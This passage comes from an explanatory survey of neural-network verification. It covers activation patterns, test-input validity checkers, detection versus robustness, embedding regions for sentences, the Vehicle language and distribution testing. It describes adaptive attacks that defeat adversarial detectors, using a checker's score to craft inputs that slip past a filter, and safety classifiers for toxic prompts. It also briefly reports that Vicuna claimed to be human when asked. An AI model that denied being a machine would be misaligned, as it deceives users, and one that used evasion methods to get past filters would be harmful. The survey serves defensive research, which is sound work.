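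With hundreds of neurons and thousands of images, a few odd images would remove many neurons from the pattern. Geng and colleagues therefore include a neuron if it is in the same state for at least a share δ of the training images. Lowering δ admits more neurons, which makes the pattern harder to follow. They mined one pattern for each of the ten digits in MNIST and tried all ten on the 10,000 test images. Their counts add up to these totals:

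| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, coverage ranges from 71% for the digit 8 to 84% for the digit 1. The patterns at this level contain more than 700 neurons. If each of 700 neurons independently deviated from the pattern on 1% of the images, fewer than one image in a thousand would match the whole pattern. Coverage is much higher because most neurons deviate less often and the deviations tend to occur in the same unusual images.

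A verifier then proved that the network recognizes a 1 in every image that follows the 1 pattern at δ = 0.99, however far that image is from any training image. It also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits. But at δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any pair of digits, an image that follows both patterns.

No pattern exists at δ = 1 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For these, the researchers used looser thresholds and limited the proof to images that follow the pattern and lie within a ball around a given photograph. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual radius for these problems, they ruled out one particular wrong label for three of seven photographs.

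Geng and colleagues call the pattern for the digit 1 a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of that digit. However, the pattern consists of one network's neurons, and the proof only shows that this network will classify images that follow the pattern as 1. If the network misclassifies a scribble as a 1, the scribble may follow the pattern too. Anyone who retrains the network has to mine and prove the patterns again.

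### Patterns with fewer neurons

Many of the 700 neurons are unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time. In the six-neuron example, the algorithm would first drop the condition on neuron 1 and use the verifier to check whether the network still assigns every input that follows ∗ ∗ 0 1 0 1 to the green class. It would restore the condition if the check failed, then move on to the next neuron. The final pattern is minimal, meaning that dropping any remaining condition would make the proof fail. Removing conditions in a different order could produce a different minimal pattern, possibly with fewer neurons.

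These are the results for three digits, on an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons:

| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Coverage of test images before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images, compared with 84% in the earlier work at the same δ, and the reason isn't clear. Removing neurons increases coverage substantially in either case. Removing them one at a time requires one verifier call per neuron, or more than 700 per digit. A faster version removes random groups of neurons at once, which took about 30 calls and reached 93% to 94% coverage.

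The region of images that follow the pattern also grew, by an estimated factor of a million to a billion. The larger region makes the safety proof more useful, but it also means that more fake images could pass as genuine.

### Checkers for generated test images

Software testers use programs that alter or generate images until a network gives a wrong answer, and they want to discard failures on images that make no sense. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes a checker for this purpose, built from an autoencoder. An autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so the quality of the reconstruction can serve as a score.

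Dola and colleagues decide which score is good enough by using a second collection of images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothes when the task is to read digits. They choose the threshold that best separates the two collections. The checker made few errors on handwritten digits and clothes. When they applied it to the output of three published test generators, they found that, on average, 42% of the tests were invalid. One generator, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests.

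Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Testers often measure thoroughness by the share of a network's neurons that their tests switch on. In one case, the first 100 valid tests switched on 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

All of these figures depend on the autoencoder's classifications. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared such classifications with human judgments. They used Dola and colleagues' checker, called DAIV, and a similar one called SelfOracle, which needs no second collection. SelfOracle measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the real training images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, here 0.01%, would fail.

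Five test generators produced images from three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet (photographs of a thousand kinds of object). Through a crowdsourcing website, 220 people labelled the images or marked them as not belonging to the task. Two people saw each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images that received conflicting answers. The participants judged whether an image was recognizable, which is a weaker requirement than realism. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognizable as an animal.

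They report that the checkers agreed with the people 78% of the time and call this a good match. But most of the images were recognizable. A checker that accepted everything would have scored 88% by the same kind of average. The added-up counts show the weakness more directly:

| Checker | Recognizable images accepted | Unrecognizable images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 (74%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
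| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 (87%) | 29 of 95 (31%) |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections, and 30 of DAIV's 40, were house numbers from one generator, DeepJanus, which turns a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and redraws the digit in black and white. The checkers rejected all but one of these images, although people could read 46 of the 76. On MNIST, both checkers rejected many readable digits because the background was not perfectly black. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks in which people saw no object. The autoencoder had learned to reproduce edges and textures from a very varied collection, and the patchworks were made of familiar ones. The checkers measured whether an image had the same surface features as the training data, which was often a poor indicator of whether it showed anything recognizable.

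### A five that became a one

Test generators usually alter an image with a known label and keep the original label. If a network then gives a different answer, the generator reports an error. Riccio and Tonella asked people what the altered images showed. Among the recognizable house numbers, only 38% on average still showed the original digit.

The worst case was Sinvad, which generates images by changing an image model's latent values. People could read 90% of its house numbers, but only 9% still showed the digit 5 they had started from. One had become a clear 1, so a network that answers "1" would be right, but the test would count that answer as a failure.

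An autoencoder can't detect this, because a good picture of a 1 is as typical of house numbers as a good picture of a 5. The same problem arises with altered loan applications, where a permitted change can alter the correct decision. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses 364 human judges instead of automatic checkers. The judges assess whether each image belongs to the task and which label it should have.

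### Asking a person only when the checker is unsure

Human judges are expensive, so a compromise is to ask them only about difficult cases. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company that inspects photographs of power grids for faults. To test whether its neural network would work in Canada, the company adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea. Some of the resulting images are useless, for instance when the snow hides the equipment completely.

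One checker compares each altered photograph with its original using 13 measures, such as differences in texture and in the objects that another network finds. A simple classifier combines the measures into a verdict. When its confidence is too low for some images, a person labels a few of them and the classifier trains again with the new labels, until every image has a verdict. The method averaged 97% accuracy on two data sets, clearly higher than two earlier checkers that each used a single measure and the same amount of human work. It can't check a photograph without the original.

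Images that a network misclassifies also need closer checking than other images. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a generator that uses language and image models to alter photographs. People correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 altered images, but they accepted only 82.7% of the images that the network under test had misclassified. This is expected because a network is more likely to fail on an image that is hard to recognize, so a search for failures collects the generator's mistakes.

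*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) measures the effect of shrinking a generator's latent numbers towards their average, which makes the images more typical. Without shrinking, two people accepted 11 of 25 generated MNIST failures (44%). With moderate shrinking, the share rose to 80%. The drawback, as with VeriFlow's most typical images, is that unusual but real inputs become less likely to appear in the test.

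### Detecting an attack is about as hard as resisting it

None of these images was designed to get past the check. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples has only a limited advantage over classifying them correctly. Many researchers have tried detection because rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than working out what it originally showed.

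In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust for a genuine image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A classifier without the option to reject is robust at some distance if it labels every image within that distance correctly. The theorem states:

a detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, for at least the same share of genuine images

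Given a possibly altered image y, the new classifier runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects y, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker made y by altering a genuine image x by at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted image, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image it finds is within ε/2 of y, and y is within ε/2 of x, so that image is within ε of x. The detector is robust at this distance, so the label it gives that image is correct.

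For example, suppose each image is a single number, with 0 a genuine cat and 10 a genuine dog, and the detector accepts only numbers within 1 of either. The detector is robust at distance 8, since no change of 8 or less turns the cat into an accepted dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted numbers only between 0 and 1, and labels the input a cat. By the same argument, an error-correcting code, which protects messages from transmission errors, can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

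Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, so it may reject genuine images for which the classifier isn't robust.

Both constructions require a search through all images in a ball, which is generally intractable for a large network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. It rules out a detector that is far more robust than any possible classifier, including classifiers with unlimited time to examine each image. It doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, and people's ability to ignore small changes suggests that robust classification is possible. The construction uses no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

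The proof needs a measure of distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual way of measuring an adversarial patch, a sticker that covers part of an image, doesn't have this property. The theorem also applies only to altered versions of genuine images, so it doesn't limit how well a detector could recognize a fully synthetic photograph that is far from any genuine one.

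### Attackers who know about the detector

The theorem gives a way to judge claims about detectors. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data withstood known attacks on about 79% of the images at a radius of 4/255, and a claim of 90% would have been hard to believe. By the theorem, a detector with 90% at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, although a slow one, so a claim to have such a detector deserves similar doubt even though it sounds less remarkable.

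Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best classifiers in this way. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, but none of the publications mentioned such a breakthrough. One detector reportedly achieved 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the theorem would imply a classifier that also achieved 75%, while the best real classifier reached 30%. Another supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace the image with a real image of a different digit.

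These figures arose mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and searches for a change that fools both. When other researchers later tried such attacks, they completely broke many of the detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already re-examined ten detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them, and that the features thought to be typical of adversarial images were not.

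A checker can help an attacker. Dola and colleagues added their autoencoder's score to the goal of an existing test generator, so that it searched for images that both misled a network and passed the check. On handwritten digits, this produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests as before. This is useful for testing, but an attacker could use the same search to get past the checker when it serves as a filter.

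Activation patterns have not been tested in a comparable way. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier that no verifier can yet handle. They made 100 adversarial images from each of a selection of photographs, and the patterns rejected every adversarial image. The two attacks they used targeted the classifier, not the pattern check, so the result is weak evidence that the patterns would stop an adaptive attacker. The patterns also covered only about 40% of the training images of their class, so a filter built from them would reject most genuine photographs.

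Formal verification provides a detector whose guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers. For each incoming image, a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε/2, and the system rejects the image if the proof fails. By Tramèr's converse, this detector is robust at ε for every genuine image around which the verifier can prove the correct label at ε/2. Knowing the method doesn't help the attacker, because the guarantee covers every possible change up to size ε.

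On CIFAR-10, certified detectors still offer no guarantee for roughly two thirds of genuine images. At the time of Tramèr's work, the best certified robust accuracy for classifiers at 8/255 was 33%, which implies a detector with the same figure at 16/255. A practical certified detector reached 32% at 16/255. Ladner and colleagues list 35.49% for classifiers in 2026, which raises the implied detector figure by less than three percentage points.

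## Sentences and the regions that stand for them

Verifiers work on regions of numbers, such as the small balls around images. A photograph can be made slightly brighter, but text is discrete, so there is nothing halfway between "robot" and "robots". To use verifiers on text, researchers first turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, using an embedding, which is usually a trained neural network. A good embedding places sentences with similar meanings close together, so a region around one vector should stand for many ways of saying the same thing.

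Suppose an embedding gives each sentence only two numbers:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.50, 0.20) |
| Are you a robt? | (0.47, 0.26) |
| Arre you a robot? | (0.53, 0.18) |
| Am I speaking with a person? | (0.10, 0.60) |
| Are you a chump? | (0.52, 0.22) |

The smallest box around the three spellings of "Are you a robot?" runs from 0.47 to 0.53 on one coordinate and from 0.18 to 0.26 on the other. A verifier may prove that a network classifies every point in this box as a question about whether the speaker is a machine, though most of these points don't correspond to any sentence. The proof doesn't cover "Am I speaking with a person?", which asks the same thing but lies outside the box. It also guarantees that the network misclassifies "Are you a chump?", because that sentence lies inside the box.

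Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (*NLP Verification*, 2024) call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. They developed a method to reduce it and several ways to measure what remains.

### Boxes around altered sentences

Casadio and colleagues used two collections of English questions. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 entries, half of which ask, clearly or possibly, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other collection has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others. For each collection, a small network has to recognize the sensitive questions so that a chatbot can admit to being a machine or decline to give medical advice. Instructing a chatbot to do this without such a network worked badly. When Vicuna, an open language model, was told to answer every question about its nature with a fixed sentence, it said in at least five cases that it was human.

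The method has five steps:

1. A program alters each sensitive question. It changes characters ("Are you a ronot?") or words ("Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"), or has a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
2. An embedding turns the original and its altered versions into vectors.
3. The program fits a region around these vectors.
4. The network trains on the regions. In each one, the training algorithm searches for a point that the network classifies badly and adjusts the network to get it right.
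5. A verifier tries to prove that the network recognizes every point in each region as a sensitive question.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, but computing it takes too long when the vectors have many coordinates. Casadio and colleagues use boxes instead, and rotate them to fit the data so that they contain less empty space. For example, an upright box around the points (0, 0), (1, 1.1) and (2, 2) has an area of 4. A box turned to lie along the diagonal is about 2.83 long and 0.07 wide, with an area of about 0.2.

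The regions can also be zonotopes, which are shapes with slanted sides. CORA, a verifier that supports both boxes and zonotopes, verified 29.1% of regions in one test on the medical queries, and using zonotopes raised that to 55.7%. α,β-CROWN doesn't support zonotopes, but it verified 88.4% of the rotated boxes in the same test, so the choice of verifier mattered more than the shape.

### Small enough to verify, large enough to hold sentences

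To find out how many sentences the regions capture, Casadio and colleagues generated a large set of altered versions of the sensitive training questions and counted how many fell inside at least one region. They compared the fitted boxes with cubes of a fixed size around each question and with a single box around the whole class, shrunk until it contained no questions from the other class. These are the results for a network without special training, using the verifier ERAN:

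| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes fitted to altered sentences | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

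The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no altered sentences, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical queries. Casadio and colleagues call such a result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The single box captures the most sentences, but the verifier can't prove anything about it.

The vectors have 30 coordinates, so a cube with a radius of 0.05 has a volume of 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. The boxes fitted to the robot questions have about the same average volume but contain more sentences, and the verifier proves more of them. The improvement therefore comes from the boxes' shape. Together, these boxes fill less than a billionth of a billionth of the space spanned by the data but contain nearly half of the altered sentences.

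The percentages of sentences inside regions count all regions, including those the verifier couldn't prove, so 47.7% is not the share of sentences with a guarantee. Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 11.7% of the fitted boxes for the robot questions and 61.6% for the medical queries. Training on the boxes raised these figures to 45.1% and 82.2%, while accuracy on ordinary test questions fell by about one percentage point. Adding the altered sentences to the training data without searching the boxes for bad points did not help, and on the medical queries it lowered the share verified to 38.2%.

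In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined all three kinds of alteration and counted only sentences inside verified boxes. They report that these boxes held up to 70.6% of the altered medical queries and 21.7% of the altered robot questions. However, the number of test sentences equals the number of alterations used to build the boxes (15,530 for the medical queries), so they were probably the same sentences. Each unfiltered box is built to contain its own alterations, so the share of sentences inside verified boxes largely repeats the share of boxes verified. For the network without special training, the two figures are 58.8% and 58.7%.

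The earlier table is better evidence because it includes kinds of alteration that were not used to build the boxes. But all its test sentences are machine-made variants of the training questions, so coverage of new questions from real users could be much lower.

### Does a paraphrase keep its meaning?

The method assumes that an altered question still belongs to the same class. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question "are you one?" It also turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into mock-Shakespearean lines such as "Baldness is upon thee!"

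Casadio and colleagues had two people judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. These are the shares for which each judge thought the label was still correct:

| Alteration | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, characters or words changed | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, rephrased by Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical queries, characters or words changed | 90% | 98% |
| Medical queries, rephrased by Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

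The judges often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. Their agreement on labels was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even occasional errors matter, because a box has to enclose every altered version. For the robot questions, the judges considered 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rephrasings wrongly labelled. If each rephrasing independently has a 20% chance of changing class, a box built from four of them has a 59% chance of enclosing at least one sentence with the wrong label. The verifier would then prove that the network misclassifies that sentence.

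People can't check tens of thousands of sentences, so Casadio and colleagues also used an automatic test, cosine similarity. It measures the angle between two vectors:

similarity(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, score 0.6. The test keeps an altered sentence only if it scores above 0.6 against the original.

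The vectors come from an embedding, so the test depends on a learned model. With three different embeddings, the test accepted 67%, 79% and 82% of the same Vicuna rephrasings of robot questions, and the scores were more favourable than the human judgments. The test is also circular when the same embedding defines the boxes. If the embedding wrongly places a sentence with a different meaning close to the original, that sentence passes the test and helps to shape the box. Filtering raised the share of boxes verified from 15.9% to 21.9% for the robot questions, but possibly only because discarding distant sentences makes the boxes smaller.

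Later evidence also suggests that cosine similarity is a weak test of meaning. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines whether embeddings can be used to distinguish statements a sentence contains from statements it doesn't. The similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 for both groups. Although this is a different task, a threshold of 0.6 would not have separated the two groups. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did much better, but a specification that relies on such a model is subject to its mistakes.

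Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting the embedding error, the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. They measured it with altered versions of the non-sensitive questions. At worst, three of 3,400 boxes for the robot questions (0.09%) contained such a sentence, and none of the medical boxes did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", an altered form of "Are you a chump?"

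The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because only about 740 of the 3,400 boxes had been verified, and the share among those is closer to 0.4%. The test also leaves out sensitive questions that lost their meaning when Vicuna rephrased them, and the human judges found that this happened often. Nobody searched for wrong sentences that would fall inside a box, as an attacker might.

### Vehicle and properties in metres

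An embedding gap also arises when the inputs are physical quantities. Engineers usually rescale measurements before giving them to a network, so a distance of 3.25 metres may become 0.90625. A verifier works only with the rescaled number, while the people who must approve a specification think in metres. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language that translates between the two.

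The example is a car that must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide, despite a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre of the road, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(x, y).

The proof has three parts. One shows that the car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies

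if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

To see why this is enough, let p be the previous position and p′ the current one. The difference p′ − p includes the old velocity and the wind, so without steering or a change in wind the next position would be p′ + (p′ − p) = 2p′ − p. The controller adds c(x, y), and the wind can shift the result by at most 1. Replacing the true positions with sensor readings adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. Daggitt and colleagues checked this argument in the proof assistant Agda, which checks each step of a proof.

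Another part of the proof connects metres to the network's own inputs. The user writes the property in metres, along with the rescaling formula (x + 4)/8. Vehicle substitutes this formula into the property and produces two queries for Marabou, one for each way of breaking the rule. Both limit the network's inputs x₀ and x₁ to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If v is the network's output, one query asks whether

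v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

is possible, and the other whether the same sum can be 2.75 or less.

The remaining part is Marabou's proof that neither violation can occur for the actual network. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training objective, so users don't have to write the property separately for each tool and risk the versions differing.

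After a successful proof, Vehicle exports the result to Agda, where the result completes the argument about the whole journey. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. The Agda proof depends on Vehicle's report of Marabou's result being correct. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translation into verifier queries is correct, but they did not prove this for the translation into Agda.

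Researchers have since extended the approach. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes exporting results to other proof assistants. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle to a network for drug delivery. Its specification takes in facts about the patient at compilation, so it can be reused for different patients.

Vehicle closes the gap for the car because the rescaling is a simple formula that works in both directions. Sentence embedding instead uses a network with millions of parameters, and most vectors don't correspond to any sentence. Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle isn't currently easy to apply to language because language lacks clearly defined criteria for correctness.

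### Swapping words in a whole transformer

One way to avoid judging paraphrases is to allow only word substitutions from a fixed list. *S-GBT* (2026) uses this kind of specification:

for all x′ in S(x): f(x′) = f(x)

Here S(x) contains every sentence made by replacing words of x with their listed synonyms. The set is finite and contains only sequences of real words. But a 20-word sentence with five choices per word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, variants, so checking them one by one is impractical. The listed synonyms are a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, where words used in similar contexts tend to be close together, so they can include opposites such as "good" and "bad".

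Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, use regions to cover all the variants at once. They look for the largest radius ε at which a verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same when every word vector moves by up to ε in each coordinate. Then they measure δ, the largest distance from any word to one of its listed substitutes. If δ ≤ ε, the proof covers every combination of substitutions, even though the region also contains meaningless points.

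They applied this to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks predicted a person's salary from a census record written as a sentence, and the substitutes were gender-related words. Chen and colleagues had first trained the word embedding to place such words very close together, so δ was only 0.0003. For a transformer with 8 blocks (groups of layers), they certified 90% of 50 sentences. With 10 blocks, the share fell to 12%, although both networks had a test accuracy of 88%. The larger network may treat men and women differently, or it may just be harder to verify. For a 3-block network that detects toxic comments, they certified 50% of sentences.

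### Eight billion parameters, one verified layer

Casadio and colleagues verify only the small classifier, which has on the order of 10,000 parameters, and not the embedding in front of it, which has between 22 million and 2.7 billion. Larger embeddings also made verification harder. At most 25% of the medical boxes passed with the largest embedding, compared with over 70% with the smallest. Casadio and colleagues suggest using a verified classifier as a filter in front of a large language model, to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed answers. Their method also produced a set of problems for the annual verification contest, and Ladner and colleagues still list that set for 2026.

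Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied similar boxes to classifiers that block toxic prompts. They built the classifiers from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the last of which has 8 billion parameters. Their proof covers only the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The lowest possible sum over a box is

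Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box in coordinate i. With weights 2 and −1, b = 0, and a box from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. This takes a single pass through the coordinates and needs no solver.

Every box failed for all three models, but these failures don't show that a harmful prompt would get through. There may be no prompt that combines the worst values of all coordinates, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the counterexamples back into text. Their conclusion that the classifiers have "safety holes" is therefore stronger than the result supports.

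They also measured how many new harmful prompts the boxes capture, using 100 prompts not used to build them. A single box built from 9,900 prompts captured 83% for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. They attribute the difference to Llama's representations of harm being widely scattered. Much of it may come from Llama's larger number of coordinates. In any given coordinate, a new prompt has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a new prompt would fall inside the whole box 86% of the time with GPT-2's usual 768 coordinates, and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096.

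As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fitted bell curves to the harmful prompts and calculated what share of the fitted distribution each classifier labels as harmful. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages apply to real prompts only to the extent that the bell curves fit them.

Randomized smoothing can handle large models without analysing their layers. It makes many randomly altered copies of a sentence, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, changing a limited number of words can't overturn it. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's answer to a single sentence, and holds only with high probability because it relies on a sample of copies. *CluCERT* (2025) uses this approach for large language models, with synonyms from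 a dictionary, nearest neighbours in an embedding and specialist word lists. It uses BERT to measure whether an altered sentence still resembles the original.

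## Testing whether a generator's whole distribution matches

Most of the guarantees so far apply to one input at a time. A generator's outputs can each satisfy such a guarantee and still form a collection that no real source would produce, as with the program that prints the same invented patient forever. Control improvisation rules out that program by capping each output's probability, but the cap would not catch the valid hospital stays that mostly lasted either no time or years. To detect both kinds of fault, researchers compare the probability distribution of a generator's outputs with a target distribution.

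### Total variation distance

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) for any set A of outcomes

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of outcomes A, where P(A) is the probability that P produces an outcome in A. It also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If one record makes up 0.1% of the real data, a generator that outputs only this record is at distance 0.999 from the real distribution. A small distance is a strong guarantee because it limits the difference on every feature, however complicated. At distance 0.01, the share of rows with any given feature differs by at most one percentage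 point between the two distributions.

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) defines a distribution tester as an algorithm that draws samples from an unknown distribution to test whether it has a required property, such as being equal to the target. The tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the distribution has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the distribution is at distance ε or more from every distribution that has it. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer. No trained generator matches its target exactly, so a practical test should also be tolerant, accepting distributions within some smaller distance of the target.

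### How many rows a test needs

The simplest target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n. A natural test counts collisions, which are pairs of identical samples. Two samples from P are identical with probability

Σ P(x)²

This is 1/n if P is uniform and at least (1 + 4ε²)/n if P is at distance ε or more from uniform, because uneven probabilities make repeats more likely. There are about m²/2 pairs among m samples, so a uniform P produces about m²/(2n) collisions. An uneven P produces at least 4ε² times this number in addition. This excess has to stand out from chance variation, which is about the square root of the expected number of collisions, or m/√(2n). That happens once m is on the order of

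√n / ε²

The harder part of the proof is bounding the variation when P is not uniform. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) does this and shows that the test works with this many samples. *Comparison Graphs* (2020) notes in its history of the problem that no other test can work with fewer, up to a constant factor.

At least √n samples are necessary because a test may need a collision to detect that a generator isn't uniform. For example, a generator that omits a randomly chosen half of the outcomes and produces the others twice as often is at distance 1/2 from uniform. Until the first collision, both this generator and a uniform one produce a list of different outcomes in random order, so no analysis of the lists can distinguish them.

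A table with 100 yes-or-no columns has n = 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows, or about 10³⁰, so √n is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A generator that writes a million rows per second would need 36 years to produce √n rows, and setting ε = 0.1 multiplies that number by 100. In a billion rows, a uniform generator has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of repeating any row. With 20 such columns, √n is only 1,024, so a full test is feasible.

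A test needs far more samples if it must also accept distributions that are merely close to uniform. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound on the order of n/log n samples for this task, where n is the number of possible records. For 100 binary columns, that is about 10²⁸ samples.

Real tables are rarely uniform, and a concentrated target requires fewer samples. Chiesa and Gur give a bound that depends on

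(Σ P(x)^(2/3))^(3/2)

instead of √n. The two are equal for a uniform distribution. If the target spreads its probability evenly over only 10,000 of the possible records, the formula gives 100. But a test of this kind needs to know the target's probability for every record, which nobody has for real patients. A tester with only samples from both the generator and the real source needs at least as many samples in the worst case. Otherwise, someone could pair it with a perfect source of random rows and test uniformity more cheaply than the limit allows.

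### Fidelity scores

People who publish synthetic data usually report fidelity scores instead of testing the whole distribution. Some scores compare the distribution of each column in the real and synthetic data, and others compare the correlation between each pair of columns. These scores can be computed from only thousands of rows, but a good score sets no upper limit on the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions.

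Suppose the target is uniform over 100 yes-or-no columns. A generator fills the first 99 columns by fair coin flips and sets the last one so that the number of yeses in the row is even. Any set of up to 99 columns then has exactly the right distribution, including every single column and every pair. Yet half of the possible rows never appear, so the generator's distance from the target is 1/2. Anyone who thought to count the yeses in each row would notice the pattern within a few dozen rows. The √n limit applies to a test that has to catch every possible fault, including ones that nobody thought of.

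A bad score is more informative than a good one. If a classifier receives equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, its accuracy can be at most (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance. An accuracy of 90% on new rows therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the distributions are close or that the classifier is too weak to find the difference. In the example with even numbers of yeses, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 75%, but one that weighs each column separately can't do better than guessing.

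Collisions, or identical outputs, also work as a one-sided check. A generator that has memorized 10,000 real records and replays them at random would score very well on tests of individual columns and correlations. But 500 of its outputs would contain about 12 identical pairs on average, which reveals the problem if real records practically never repeat. The absence of repeats would show only that the generator produces many different records, which could still be distributed differently from the real data.

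### Barbarik compares two outcomes at a time

Scores without guarantees had already misled researchers who work on samplers, which are programs that take a logical formula and return random solutions to it. Chip designers use samplers to generate varied test inputs that satisfy a specification, and usually want every solution to be equally likely. In 2018, researchers compared three samplers using statistical tests and found no difference between them, but warned that the tests were unreliable with so few samples.

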